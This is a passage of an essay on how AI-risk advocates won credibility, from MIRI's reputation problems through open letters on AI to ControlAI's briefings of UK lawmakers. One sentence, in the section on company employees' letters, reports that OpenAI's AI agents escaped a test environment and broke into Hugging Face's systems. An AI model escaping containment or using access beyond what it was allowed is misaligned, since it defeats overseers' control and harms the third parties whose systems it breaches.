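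But a sensible person who can't check someone's claim to be indispensable has good reason to ignore it, because far more people make such claims than can be right. Suppose that one in a thousand of them is right and that each claim takes 50 hours to check. Checking all thousand would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The people who keep listening have a high tolerance for strange ideas, and the author observed that such people also spend more time than average with UFO conspiracy theorists.

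Vassar's position also leaves out money and power. As one commenter pointed out, people with a lot of resources are often not very rational, but the world would still be safer if they used some of those resources to reduce existential risks.

A commenter called XiXiDu asked how a politician should decide whether to allow an AI project if the institute said it could end the world, hundreds of experts said it couldn't, and the politician had no time to study the question. Another commenter advised people to "Level up first", meaning that they should learn a subject before judging it. No legislator can do that for every field, so the advice left the institute with little to offer a government.

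### The Oxford alternative

A commenter, orthonormal, said that anyone whose priority was an academically respectable account of existential risk should fund the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford University. For a donor, this was simpler than the author's plan because it didn't require the Singularity Institute to change, or anyone to decide which of its staff's remarks were too outlandish. But it would not have undone any harm the Singularity Institute was causing.

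Later events partly support orthonormal. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence* with Oxford University Press, and it became a bestseller. Yudkowsky had been raising many of its concerns for years, and Bostrom, as an Oxford professor, could get them a hearing where Yudkowsky could not. But Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's work repeatedly, so his book owed something to the less respectable institute.

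Another commenter on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* thought the trouble was "not just a PR problem" but also a lack of technical credibility, which better manners would not have fixed. People who study epidemics have to satisfy peer reviewers and government funders, who criticize their ideas rigorously, so they learn to make claims they can defend. The institute, by contrast, relied on donations from people who already agreed with it.

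### The critic's own mistakes

The author followed his first post with three more, which went badly. In October 2010 he published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, a list of eight mistakes he had made. He had started posting during the Singularity Summit, when the staff were too busy to reply, and some readers thought he had planned it that way. He had criticised the institute without praising it, let his emotions get the better of him, made personal criticisms and shown no draft to anyone who supported the institute. He had also announced that he had very little confidence in Yudkowsky's project before explaining why.

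The last two mistakes concerned his demand that the institute be more transparent and accountable. He hadn't explained what he meant by this, and when he wrote that donors should "assume the worst" of charities that fell short, some readers took him literally. He had also compared the institute with VillageReach and StopTB, which work on health in poor countries, and many readers concluded that he opposed existential risk charities outright.

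He didn't withdraw his original argument. His experience was one more anecdote in its favour, because readers who disliked his manner had stopped taking his case seriously. But the October post also corrected factual errors. In long discussions with Shulman, he had learned of valuable work by the institute and found that he had misread some of its policies. He could have found this out before publishing if he had shown Shulman a draft.

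In February 2014 he added a note to the August post, saying he had based it on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute. He wrote that his concerns had been legitimate but less important than he had thought, and that the criticisms no longer applied to the organisation.

### Asking the critics for examples

Much of the change had come under Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in late 2011. He explained in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he had spent more than a hundred hours as an intern helping to write the institute's first strategic plan. The institute was then about eleven years old.

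In January 2012 Muehlhauser posted *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem*, which asked readers for the worst examples of the institute's arrogance and advice on what to do about it. Many told him to publish technical work. One reader had heard that the institute had enough material for 30 or 40 papers on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, but knew of no publication by any of its staff in any scientific field. This was slightly unfair, since Yudkowsky had written two chapters of a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, though neither contained new mathematics.

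A commenter who had gone through graduate school in physics said that a lack of modesty is a warning sign of a crank, and that Stephen Hawking didn't call his own discovery Hawking radiation. Another thought the staff looked to be in their early thirties and noticed that the visiting fellows were mostly students, so he advised the institute to recruit some established experts over forty.

Muehlhauser defended his colleagues in the comments. He mentioned the Sequences and an early work by Yudkowsky on Friendly AI that he considered far ahead of its time. He also mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very popular fan fiction in which Harry is a scientist. A reader explained how this list would look to an outsider: "How is this relevant to saving the world, again?" Somebody else replied that the story had helped him in every argument about existential risk he'd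 had with people his own age, because they had often read it and he could then tell them about Yudkowsky's other work. Unlike a journal article, though, fan fiction of this kind confers status only among people who have read it.

Yudkowsky thought critics had made up much of the alleged arrogance. He believed some people feel instinctive alarm when somebody attempts goals "beyond your social status", and then look for evidence to fit the feeling. He dismissed any explanation that didn't also account for readers who found the Harry Potter in his story insufferable. This test doesn't help him much, because he wrote both the story and the essays, and a reader who disliked his tone would dislike both. XiXiDu also produced quotations, including one in which Yudkowsky described leaving an AI conference early because the researchers were so far below "the big names".

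One commenter doubted that anyone who asked for papers would behave differently if the papers appeared. A long-standing donor replied that the shortage of papers was one of the main reasons he had wondered whether to keep giving. His reply is direct testimony that publishing affected at least one person's trust, and there is little other testimony like it.

### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explaining why he didn't recommend giving to the institute. He was a more formidable critic than earlier ones because the donors the institute wanted to reach respected his judgment.

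He had three objections to its view of AI. First, he argued that an AI with a carefully designed "Friendly" goal would still be extremely dangerous, because a single mistake in the design could be fatal. Second, he thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of system, which he called a tool. It would work out an answer and show it to people without acting on it, much as a mapping program suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Third, he argued that the institute's account of the future required many assumptions to be true at once, which made it less likely than it sounded.

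His objections to the organisation resembled those on LessWrong. He found few impressive endorsements, and he thought the institute's achievements didn't support its belief in its own superior rationality. But he also asked whether the institute deserved to be believed, whereas the 2010 post dealt only with whether its manner put people off.

Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed with much of it. He said that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or mistaken but never answered by the institute in clear writing. Karnofsky published this comment at the top of his critique and counted it significantly in the institute's favour. An executive director who admits that his organisation has been incompetent is speaking against its interest, like the criminal in the 1966 experiment, and that gives listeners a reason to believe him. Muehlhauser still argued,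 in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, that the institute was a good place to donate.

The two sides were still talking in January 2014. In a *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*, Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a broader category that includes disasters humanity could recover from. In 2016 he wrote that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. Nobody can say how much the institute contributed to this change, but its early claims had evidently not put him off the subject permanently.

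### A new name and technical papers

The institute became MIRI in January 2013. The immediate cause was the sale of its Singularity Summit a month earlier to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training company. The institute had agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse it with the buyer. The change may also look like a response to critics, because it dropped "Singularity", a futurist's word for the point at which machines outstrip people and events become impossible to predict. A book chapter from the changeover, by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), has the new name printed beside an e-mail address at singularity.org.

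The institute changed its work as well as its name. In 2013 it began holding regular workshops for mathematicians and published several technical papers. In one of them, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an AI that designs its own successor. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that built only successors it could prove safe would therefore have trouble trusting a successor that reasoned exactly as it did. Specialists can check work like this line by line, unlike a claim to be seeing the planet through to safety.

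The papers brought MIRI only limited technical credibility. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky helped to run, gave MIRI $500,000 despite what it described as strong reservations about the research. Open Philanthropy was not persuaded that MIRI's mathematics was likely to make AI safe.

### Weirdness points

Peter Hurford, a writer on effective charity, turned the dispute into general advice in a LessWrong post of November 2014. He argued that people take someone less seriously for each strange opinion they hear from him, so everyone has a limited number of "weirdness points" and should spend them on what matters most. In Hurford's view, an activist who asks his friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegans, pay to have their bodies frozen after death and demand open borders will meet a lot of resistance. He would do better to choose one of these causes and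 be conventional in everything else, including his clothes.

Yudkowsky had broken this rule several times. He once wrote that parents who didn't sign their children up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, were "lousy" parents. The remark had nothing to do with AI, and one commenter in 2010, who favoured cryonics himself, dreaded the day somebody would quote it at him. Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky's writing on cryonics probably helped him find unusually rational colleagues but made it harder for him to warn other AI projects.

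Hurford admitted that the evidence for his advice wasn't strong. Work by the psychologist Edwin Hollander around 1960 gives the advice some support, but suggests that people can earn points as well as spend them. In his experiments, a group listened more to an unconventional member who had conformed at first and shown himself competent. This helps explain why Hansen could risk a bold claim before the Senate and the Singularity Institute could not.

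### Reputation instead of public relations

Anna Salamon, Muehlhauser's co-author on the 2012 chapter, gave different advice in a LessWrong post of February 2021. She argued that an organisation that worries about public relations gradually loses its ability to think and speak clearly, because it has to keep guessing what might upset people and the possibilities are endless. In her view, an organisation that cares about its reputation, or honour, chooses fixed standards, such as keeping its promises and telling the truth, and tries to become known for them.

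Salamon's distinction answers part of Nesov's worry, because an organisation can protect a reputation for honesty without hiding what it believes. It helps less with the meteorite remark, since Yudkowsky was presumably being honest and his listeners still took him for a braggart. They couldn't see that he was sincere, and many would have thought him deluded if they had. A reputation for truthfulness also takes years to build, and a little-known group may get only one meeting. She argued from experience and offered no measurements.

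### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

The researcher Ben Garfinkel worried in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that some people believed Yudkowsky too readily. That April, Yudkowsky had written that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and should try to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought this view was wrong and would be very damaging if many people in the community adopted it. The post contained few substantial arguments, so he attributed its effect largely to Yudkowsky's name. By then Yudkowsky had high status among people who worried about AI, and they were treating that status as evidence, much as Hovland and Weiss's students had treated Oppenheimer's name.

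Garfinkel therefore looked at Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, to threaten human extinction within about a decade. Soon afterwards he thought his small team had a good chance of building a human-level AI by about 2010. In 2008 he expected AI to advance in a sudden leap, probably from a small project that didn't need enormous computing power. The first two forecasts were plainly wrong. Garfinkel acknowledged that people could dispute whether the third was wrong, though AI has so far advanced in steps, at large companies with enormous computing power.

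This record is a better reason for caution than Yudkowsky's manner, because it bears on how often he raises false alarms. But Garfinkel chose the examples because they counted against Yudkowsky. The two clearest failures date from when he was about twenty, and he had long since disowned much of what he wrote then. A fair score would also count his warnings about superintelligence, which began years before most AI researchers took the idea seriously. A handful of forecasts can't settle how far to trust him on extinction, but they suggest that his certainty is a poor guide to the odds.

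Yudkowsky has not become more guarded. In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, took the warning to the general public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

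## Open letters signed by famous scientists and industry insiders

One commenter advised the Singularity Institute to recruit some established experts over forty. An open letter provides some of the same benefit more quickly. People who have worked out a technical argument write a short text, then collect signatures from people a government is more likely to listen to. Signing takes a few minutes and usually requires no further work, so a small campaign can benefit from the reputations of hundreds of people it could never employ.

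### Two letters about nuclear weapons

By 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard believed that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits makes others split, and he feared that Germany would use one to build a bomb. Other physicists knew his work, but President Roosevelt had no reason to read a letter from him. In July Szilard and his colleague Eugene Wigner visited Albert Einstein on Long Island. Einstein hadn't thought of a chain reaction in uranium, but he quickly understood the argument. He later signed a letter to Roosevelt, dated 2 August, that Szilard had drafted.

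The letter was cautious. It said that physicists could almost certainly produce a chain reaction soon, that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable but much less certain, and that such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. It asked the president to appoint somebody to keep in touch with the physicists and help them raise money. Szilard considered asking the aviator Charles Lindbergh to deliver it, until Lindbergh gave a radio speech against American involvement in the war. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, took the letter to the White House in October.

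Roosevelt responded to Einstein's letter by setting up a committee, which provided $6,000 for experiments. He approved a large programme only two years later, after British scientists had calculated that a bomb was feasible. Einstein's name brought the subject to the president's attention, but the British calculations probably did more to win the money. The letter was right about the physics, and the fear of a German bomb was reasonable but mistaken. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

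The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of July 1955, written by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes. Einstein signed it a week before he died. Nine of the eleven signatories already had Nobel Prizes. One of them, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a French communist, which made it harder for either side in the Cold War to dismiss the text as the other's propaganda. Niels Bohr and Otto Hahn declined to sign, but the published list didn't show that.

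The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, which were its most definite achievement, since no government gave up its bombs because of the manifesto. The conferences began in 1957 with 22 scientists in a Canadian fishing village and gave American and Soviet scientists a way to discuss arms control unofficially. Scientists kept meeting there to work on the problem after newspapers had lost interest, and some of the ideas they worked on later went into arms treaties. The conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

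### Letters about AI before May 2023

| Letter | Organiser | What it asked for | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Research to make AI safe and beneficial | Thousands, including AI researchers and Stephen Hawking | A grant programme |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 | No large company paused |
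| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds of experts and executives | Government leaders quoted it |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A conditional ban on superintelligence | More than 700 at launch, later over 50,000 | No ban |
| July 2026 | AI company employees, with two charities | Tools for slowing AI development if necessary | More than 1,100 at launch | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

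The Future of Life Institute, a charity founded in 2014 to reduce risks from powerful technologies, wrote its first letter around the time of a conference in Puerto Rico. The letter recommended research on making AI systems do what people want, and an attached document listed specific problems. It didn't mention extinction, and almost any AI researcher could agree with it. The same month, Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million, and it gave about $7 million to 37 research projects that summer. Musk had attended the conference, so the letter may not have persuaded him to donate, but researchers who applied for grants could point to a public list of respected colleagues who thought the subject was worth studying.

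The institute's letter of March 2023 demanded much more. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and Musk, who had registered a rival AI company two weeks earlier. In the first days the list also contained false entries, which reduce the credibility of an organisation that relies on other people's names. One was for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with the letter.

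The six months passed without a pause, but the letter had some effect on politicians. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law published a reply. They disagreed with the letter's more alarmist statements but accepted its main message, and they called on the European Commission and President Biden to organise a summit on very powerful AI. They named the letter as their reason for writing, which is better evidence of its influence than the timing alone.

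### Twenty-two words

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement. It said that governments and others should make it a global priority to reduce the danger of AI wiping out humanity, "alongside" other threats to whole societies, including nuclear war and pandemics. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

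The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement was meant to overcome this. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports a simpler explanation from Dan Hendrycks, the center's director: the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

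A short statement is easier to sign because a signatory has to accept all of it. Suppose 90 of every 100 experts would accept any given clause, and their opinions on different clauses are unrelated. A letter with one clause could then attract 90 signatures, but one with ten clauses could attract only about 35 (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The real loss would be smaller because opinions on different clauses are correlated. For example, someone who wants an AI pause probably also wants inspectors.

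The signature counts in the table are weak evidence against this, because the March 2023 letter was open to the public, while the Center for AI Safety chose whose names to publish on its one-sentence statement. The longer March letter got far more signatures, but the short statement's advantage was in who signed it. Altman and Hassabis had not signed the March letter, which called on them to stop work, but they did sign the statement, which recommended no specific action.

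The statement also left out almost everything a government would need to set policy. It gave no probability or date for extinction and didn't explain how AI might kill everyone. "Alongside" pandemics and nuclear war could mean spending as much on AI as on those dangers, or merely giving it some attention. A signatory could want to ban advanced AI, license it, or build it first in the hope of doing so more carefully than others. People who disagreed completely about policy could therefore sign the same sentence, which made the list look more united than it was. Some critics suspected the company signatories of seeking favourable rules, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the statement was a marketing ploy.

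Signatures also show only who agreed. LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, thought the danger was greatly exaggerated and did not sign. A minister who saw two famous names on the statement and none against it could easily have overestimated how much specialists agreed.

Surveys are better evidence on this point because they also include people who wouldn't sign. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, but it does provide a numerical estimate. A 5 per cent chance is high enough to support the claim that the risk deserves priority, though it also shows that most of the researchers did not expect extinction.

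### From the statement to Bletchley

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The government had become interested in the subject before the statement appeared, so the statement may not have led to the summit, even though the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced it eight days later. In April the government had committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI. On 24 May, six days before the statement, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". In April the European legislators had also asked for a summit.

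The statement reached the leaders involved. Within a day or so, Sunak told the public that the government was looking at the matter "very carefully". In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the statement to the European Parliament in her annual address. Sunak quoted it in a speech a week before the Bletchley summit. *Big bang, low bar* also notes how surprising it was that the question of extinction had reached the White House and Downing Street before the summit.

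Sunak and von der Leyen therefore knew of the statement and used it to explain why they were acting. It gave them a respectable source for a claim that would have sounded strange coming from a politician, much as Einstein's signature had made Szilard's claim respectable. Their speeches don't show that they would have done less without it. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the March letter and private meetings with company heads came shortly before the summit was announced, and any of them may have mattered more than the statement. Settling the question would take documents or testimony from the officials who planned the summit.

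The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models but did not mention extinction. It also covered bias and privacy. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. As with Pugwash, the institute's continuing technical work may matter more than the declaration, though the Russell–Einstein Manifesto's link to Pugwash is much clearer than the 2023 statement's link to the institute.

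Campaigners later used the statement with British lawmakers, but some lawmakers had already objected to its emphasis. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The committee did not rule out catastrophic risks.

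### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Researchers who study the social effects of AI had made the distraction objection before the Lords did. The first footnote of the March 2023 letter cited a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Within days, the four replied that the letter ignored existing harms, such as the exploitation of data labelers and the spread of biased systems. That summer, Alex Hanna and Bender argued in *Scientific American* that talk of the end of humanity served AI companies' interests. An editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday.

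The objection requires that talk of extinction causes people to do less about present harms, not only that those harms are real or urgent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the steps. One version holds that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, which draws attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings, without the warnings causing the investment. Even if the warnings did bring in investment, that alone wouldn't show that anyone had neglected biased software or the people it affects.

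Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the objection. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterward. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A comparison group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

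The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people rate AI as less capable of causing immediate harms, and in the first experiment people who had read about extinction rated it 0.18 points more capable of this than the comparison group did. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

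One result suggested distraction. In the second experiment, which had 3,000 participants, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, this narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Since the larger experiment did not repeat the finding, Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction.

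These experiments are evidence that people can worry about more than one kind of AI risk at a time, but they are much weaker evidence about governments. A survey participant can rate two problems highly without giving anything up, but a parliament that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend the same afternoon on welfare algorithms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the findings don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the regulatory agenda. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

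The record of governments so far doesn't settle this. The European Union went on to pass its AI Act, which restricts uses such as social scoring and has separate rules for the most capable models. This shows legislators can deal with both. But nobody can know what they would have done if extinction had never come up, and time is more clearly limited at a summit than in newspaper coverage. A proper test of the objection would compare budgets, staff and hours of debate.

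### Royalty, celebrities and a request for a ban

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The statement was only 30 words long, eight more than the one-sentence statement of May 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the earlier statement, but none of them signed this one, apparently because it asked them to stop.

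The institute sought support elsewhere. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities, including the businessman Richard Branson, had signed the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence when it launched. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, had also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number of signatories at more than 50,000.

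A signer's fame outside the subject is poor evidence that a danger is real. Prince Harry can't check whether a superintelligence would be controllable, and if he relied on Hinton's judgment, his signature adds little evidence to Hinton's. Einstein's signature in 1939 was stronger evidence because, although fission was not his field, he had the training to follow Szilard's reasoning and could have refused to sign if he had found a mistake.

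Celebrity signatures are better evidence about public opinion. The statement asked for public support as well as scientific agreement, and a list that includes both Bannon and a British prince suggests that concern isn't confined to one party or class. This could help with legislators, because partisan audiences sharply distrust academics from the other side, but it could also annoy people who dislike any of the names. The institute's March 2026 text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, is a poor comparison for judging the effect of fame because unions, religious bodies and campaign groups endorsed it as organisations. A legislator is more likely to ask how many members these groups have than how famous they are.

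### Letters from inside the companies

AI company employees have a stronger claim to be heard than a prince, because some of them have seen systems that outsiders haven't. They also stand to lose money if governments slow the industry. In 1945 Szilard organised a similar petition by insiders. He and dozens of colleagues on the bomb project asked President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender on published terms, but the petition did not reach Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

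In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. They were criticising their employers and asking for protection from retaliation, so signing was risky.

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, was much larger and more comfortable to sign. It said that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a "real risk" of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two charities, Guidelight AI Standards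 and Encode AI, helped to organise it. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the first day. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, which suggests that nearly a quarter saw some disadvantage in giving their names. But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees take little risk in signing a letter their employer supports, so this letter is weaker evidence of personal sacrifice than the 2024 letter, though it is still good evidence of what many insiders believed.

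It also allowed a calculation that most open letters don't, because outsiders could estimate how many people might have signed. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced figures that compared the early signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
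| Google and its DeepMind laboratory | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 4 per cent of the three workforces had signed. The other 96 per cent did not necessarily disagree, since many employees may not have seen the letter or worked on anything relevant to it. The share among senior researchers seems to have been much higher. But the phrase "more than a thousand employees" makes the signatories sound like a larger part of the industry than they were.

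The wording again did much to attract signatures. The letter asked for the ability to slow down later without saying that anyone should slow down now. It avoided the word "pause" and didn't mention extinction. thezvi thought it had gone about as far as it could without losing important signatories, and considered the compromise worthwhile.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft. He objected to its opening line, which said AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was "not guaranteed". He wrote that experts were arguing over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was between 2 and 20 per cent or above 90, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean hacking incidents to a casual reader and human extinction to a signatory.

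As Soares pointed out, a vague phrase can win a signature from someone who means something much milder than the organisers do, and a legislator then can't tell what the signatory believes. The comments on the letter's website show how much the signatories disagreed. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. A government that accepted the letter's request would still have to decide who could order a slowdown, on what evidence, and how to check that China was complying.

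By contrast, an open letter of October 2026 called for measures that an inspector could check. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that the letter asked companies to keep AI models capable of cyber attacks physically or logically separate from outside networks by default, and to report failures to a new international body. Hinton, Bengio and 461 other experts from 34 countries signed. That is well under half the number of employees who signed the July letter, but the totals aren't strictly comparable because the two letters were addressed to different groups.

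Opponents of restrictions can collect signatures too. The software developer Simon Willison noted that just before the July letter, companies had signed another letter defending open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. A legislator who received both letters would find impressive names on each side and would still need to examine the arguments.

The July letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This makes the letter's effect hard to isolate. Axios reports that Altman told journalists, the day after the letter's release, that he had discussed the need to pace AI development with White House officials, but the incident gave him reason to do so even without the letter. Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that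 Anthropic had already called in June for an option to slow or pause dangerous work.

Some legislators did use insiders' warnings to argue for regulation. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari asks how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies must give warnings before Congress regulates those companies. She was responding to a post by Meta's chief AI officer and did not mention the letter. She called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which went well beyond what the employees had asked for.

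## ControlAI: briefing lawmakers in plain terms about extinction

From late 2024, ControlAI, a small campaign group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, briefed British lawmakers in person. It showed them the one-sentence statement of May 2023 and its list of signatories, and asked them to sign a text containing the word "extinction". Like the Singularity Institute in 2010, the group had an alarming claim and little status. It had no contacts in Parliament, and Leticia García Martínez, who led the briefings, was an economist, not an AI researcher.

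### From a cold e-mail to a signature

García Martínez (2025) describes the campaign in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then wrote to others without an introduction. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She offered a 45-minute briefing, kept writing to people who hadn't answered, and tried to end each meeting by asking which colleague might be interested. ControlAI asked the lawmakers it briefed to sign a campaign statement, and later encouraged supporters to speak out in Parliament and the press.

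Lawmakers had little other help with the subject. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Several people said that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that hearing about the risks was refreshing.

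She began by handing over the 2023 list, explaining who Hinton and Bengio were, and waiting while the lawmaker read the names. If she had opened by saying that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker would have asked how, and she thought she lacked the authority to make the case convincingly on her own. After the lawmaker had read the list, she explained that developers train AI systems rather than programming them line by line, and that nobody fully understands how the resulting systems work.

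Other people's status therefore got García Martínez a hearing, and the meeting was long enough for lawmakers to question the argument. This is better than a list of names alone, although lawmakers new to the subject still depended on her to choose the evidence. Some objected that company heads exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. She replied that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some former employees had been willing to give up valuable shares. Her reply addresses the suspicion that the warnings are self-interested, but it doesn't show that Hinton or the employees were right.

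García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a follow-up covering the period to February 2026, that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because they took the greatest risk by signing. The number of supporters then rose steadily with each briefing. After 40 or 50 signatures, supporters started introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to get. A colleague's signature shows an MP that signing is politically safe, but it adds little evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, since the colleague has probably heard the same briefing.

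### What the lawmakers signed

The three-paragraph campaign statement opens by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for its uses in science and medicine, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by calling on the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

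The word "extinction" appears only in a sentence reporting what experts have said. A lawmaker who doubted that AI could kill everyone could still sign that sentence, because the experts did say it. Signatories themselves make only the milder claim about security. García Martínez accurately describes them as having "acknowledged the concern" about extinction, which is weaker than saying they share it.

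The opening also makes the experts look a little more varied than they are. Hassabis is both a Nobel laureate and the head of an AI company. He and Hinton won their prizes in 2024, the year after they signed. The text leaves out specialists who disagree, such as LeCun.

The statement's request was modest. Labour had promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the government to keep that promise. The statement doesn't ask for a ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI began to press for once lawmakers knew the subject better, so not every signatory necessarily supports one.

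When ControlAI first showed the text to staffers and MPs, they told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She was discouraged and at times believed them, but the prediction was wrong, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. She advises other campaigners to ask how many people a piece of feedback comes from, and to demand much more evidence before changing a central message than before changing a detail. Keeping the word worked for her, but campaigners who ignored similar warnings and failed are less likely to have written about it.

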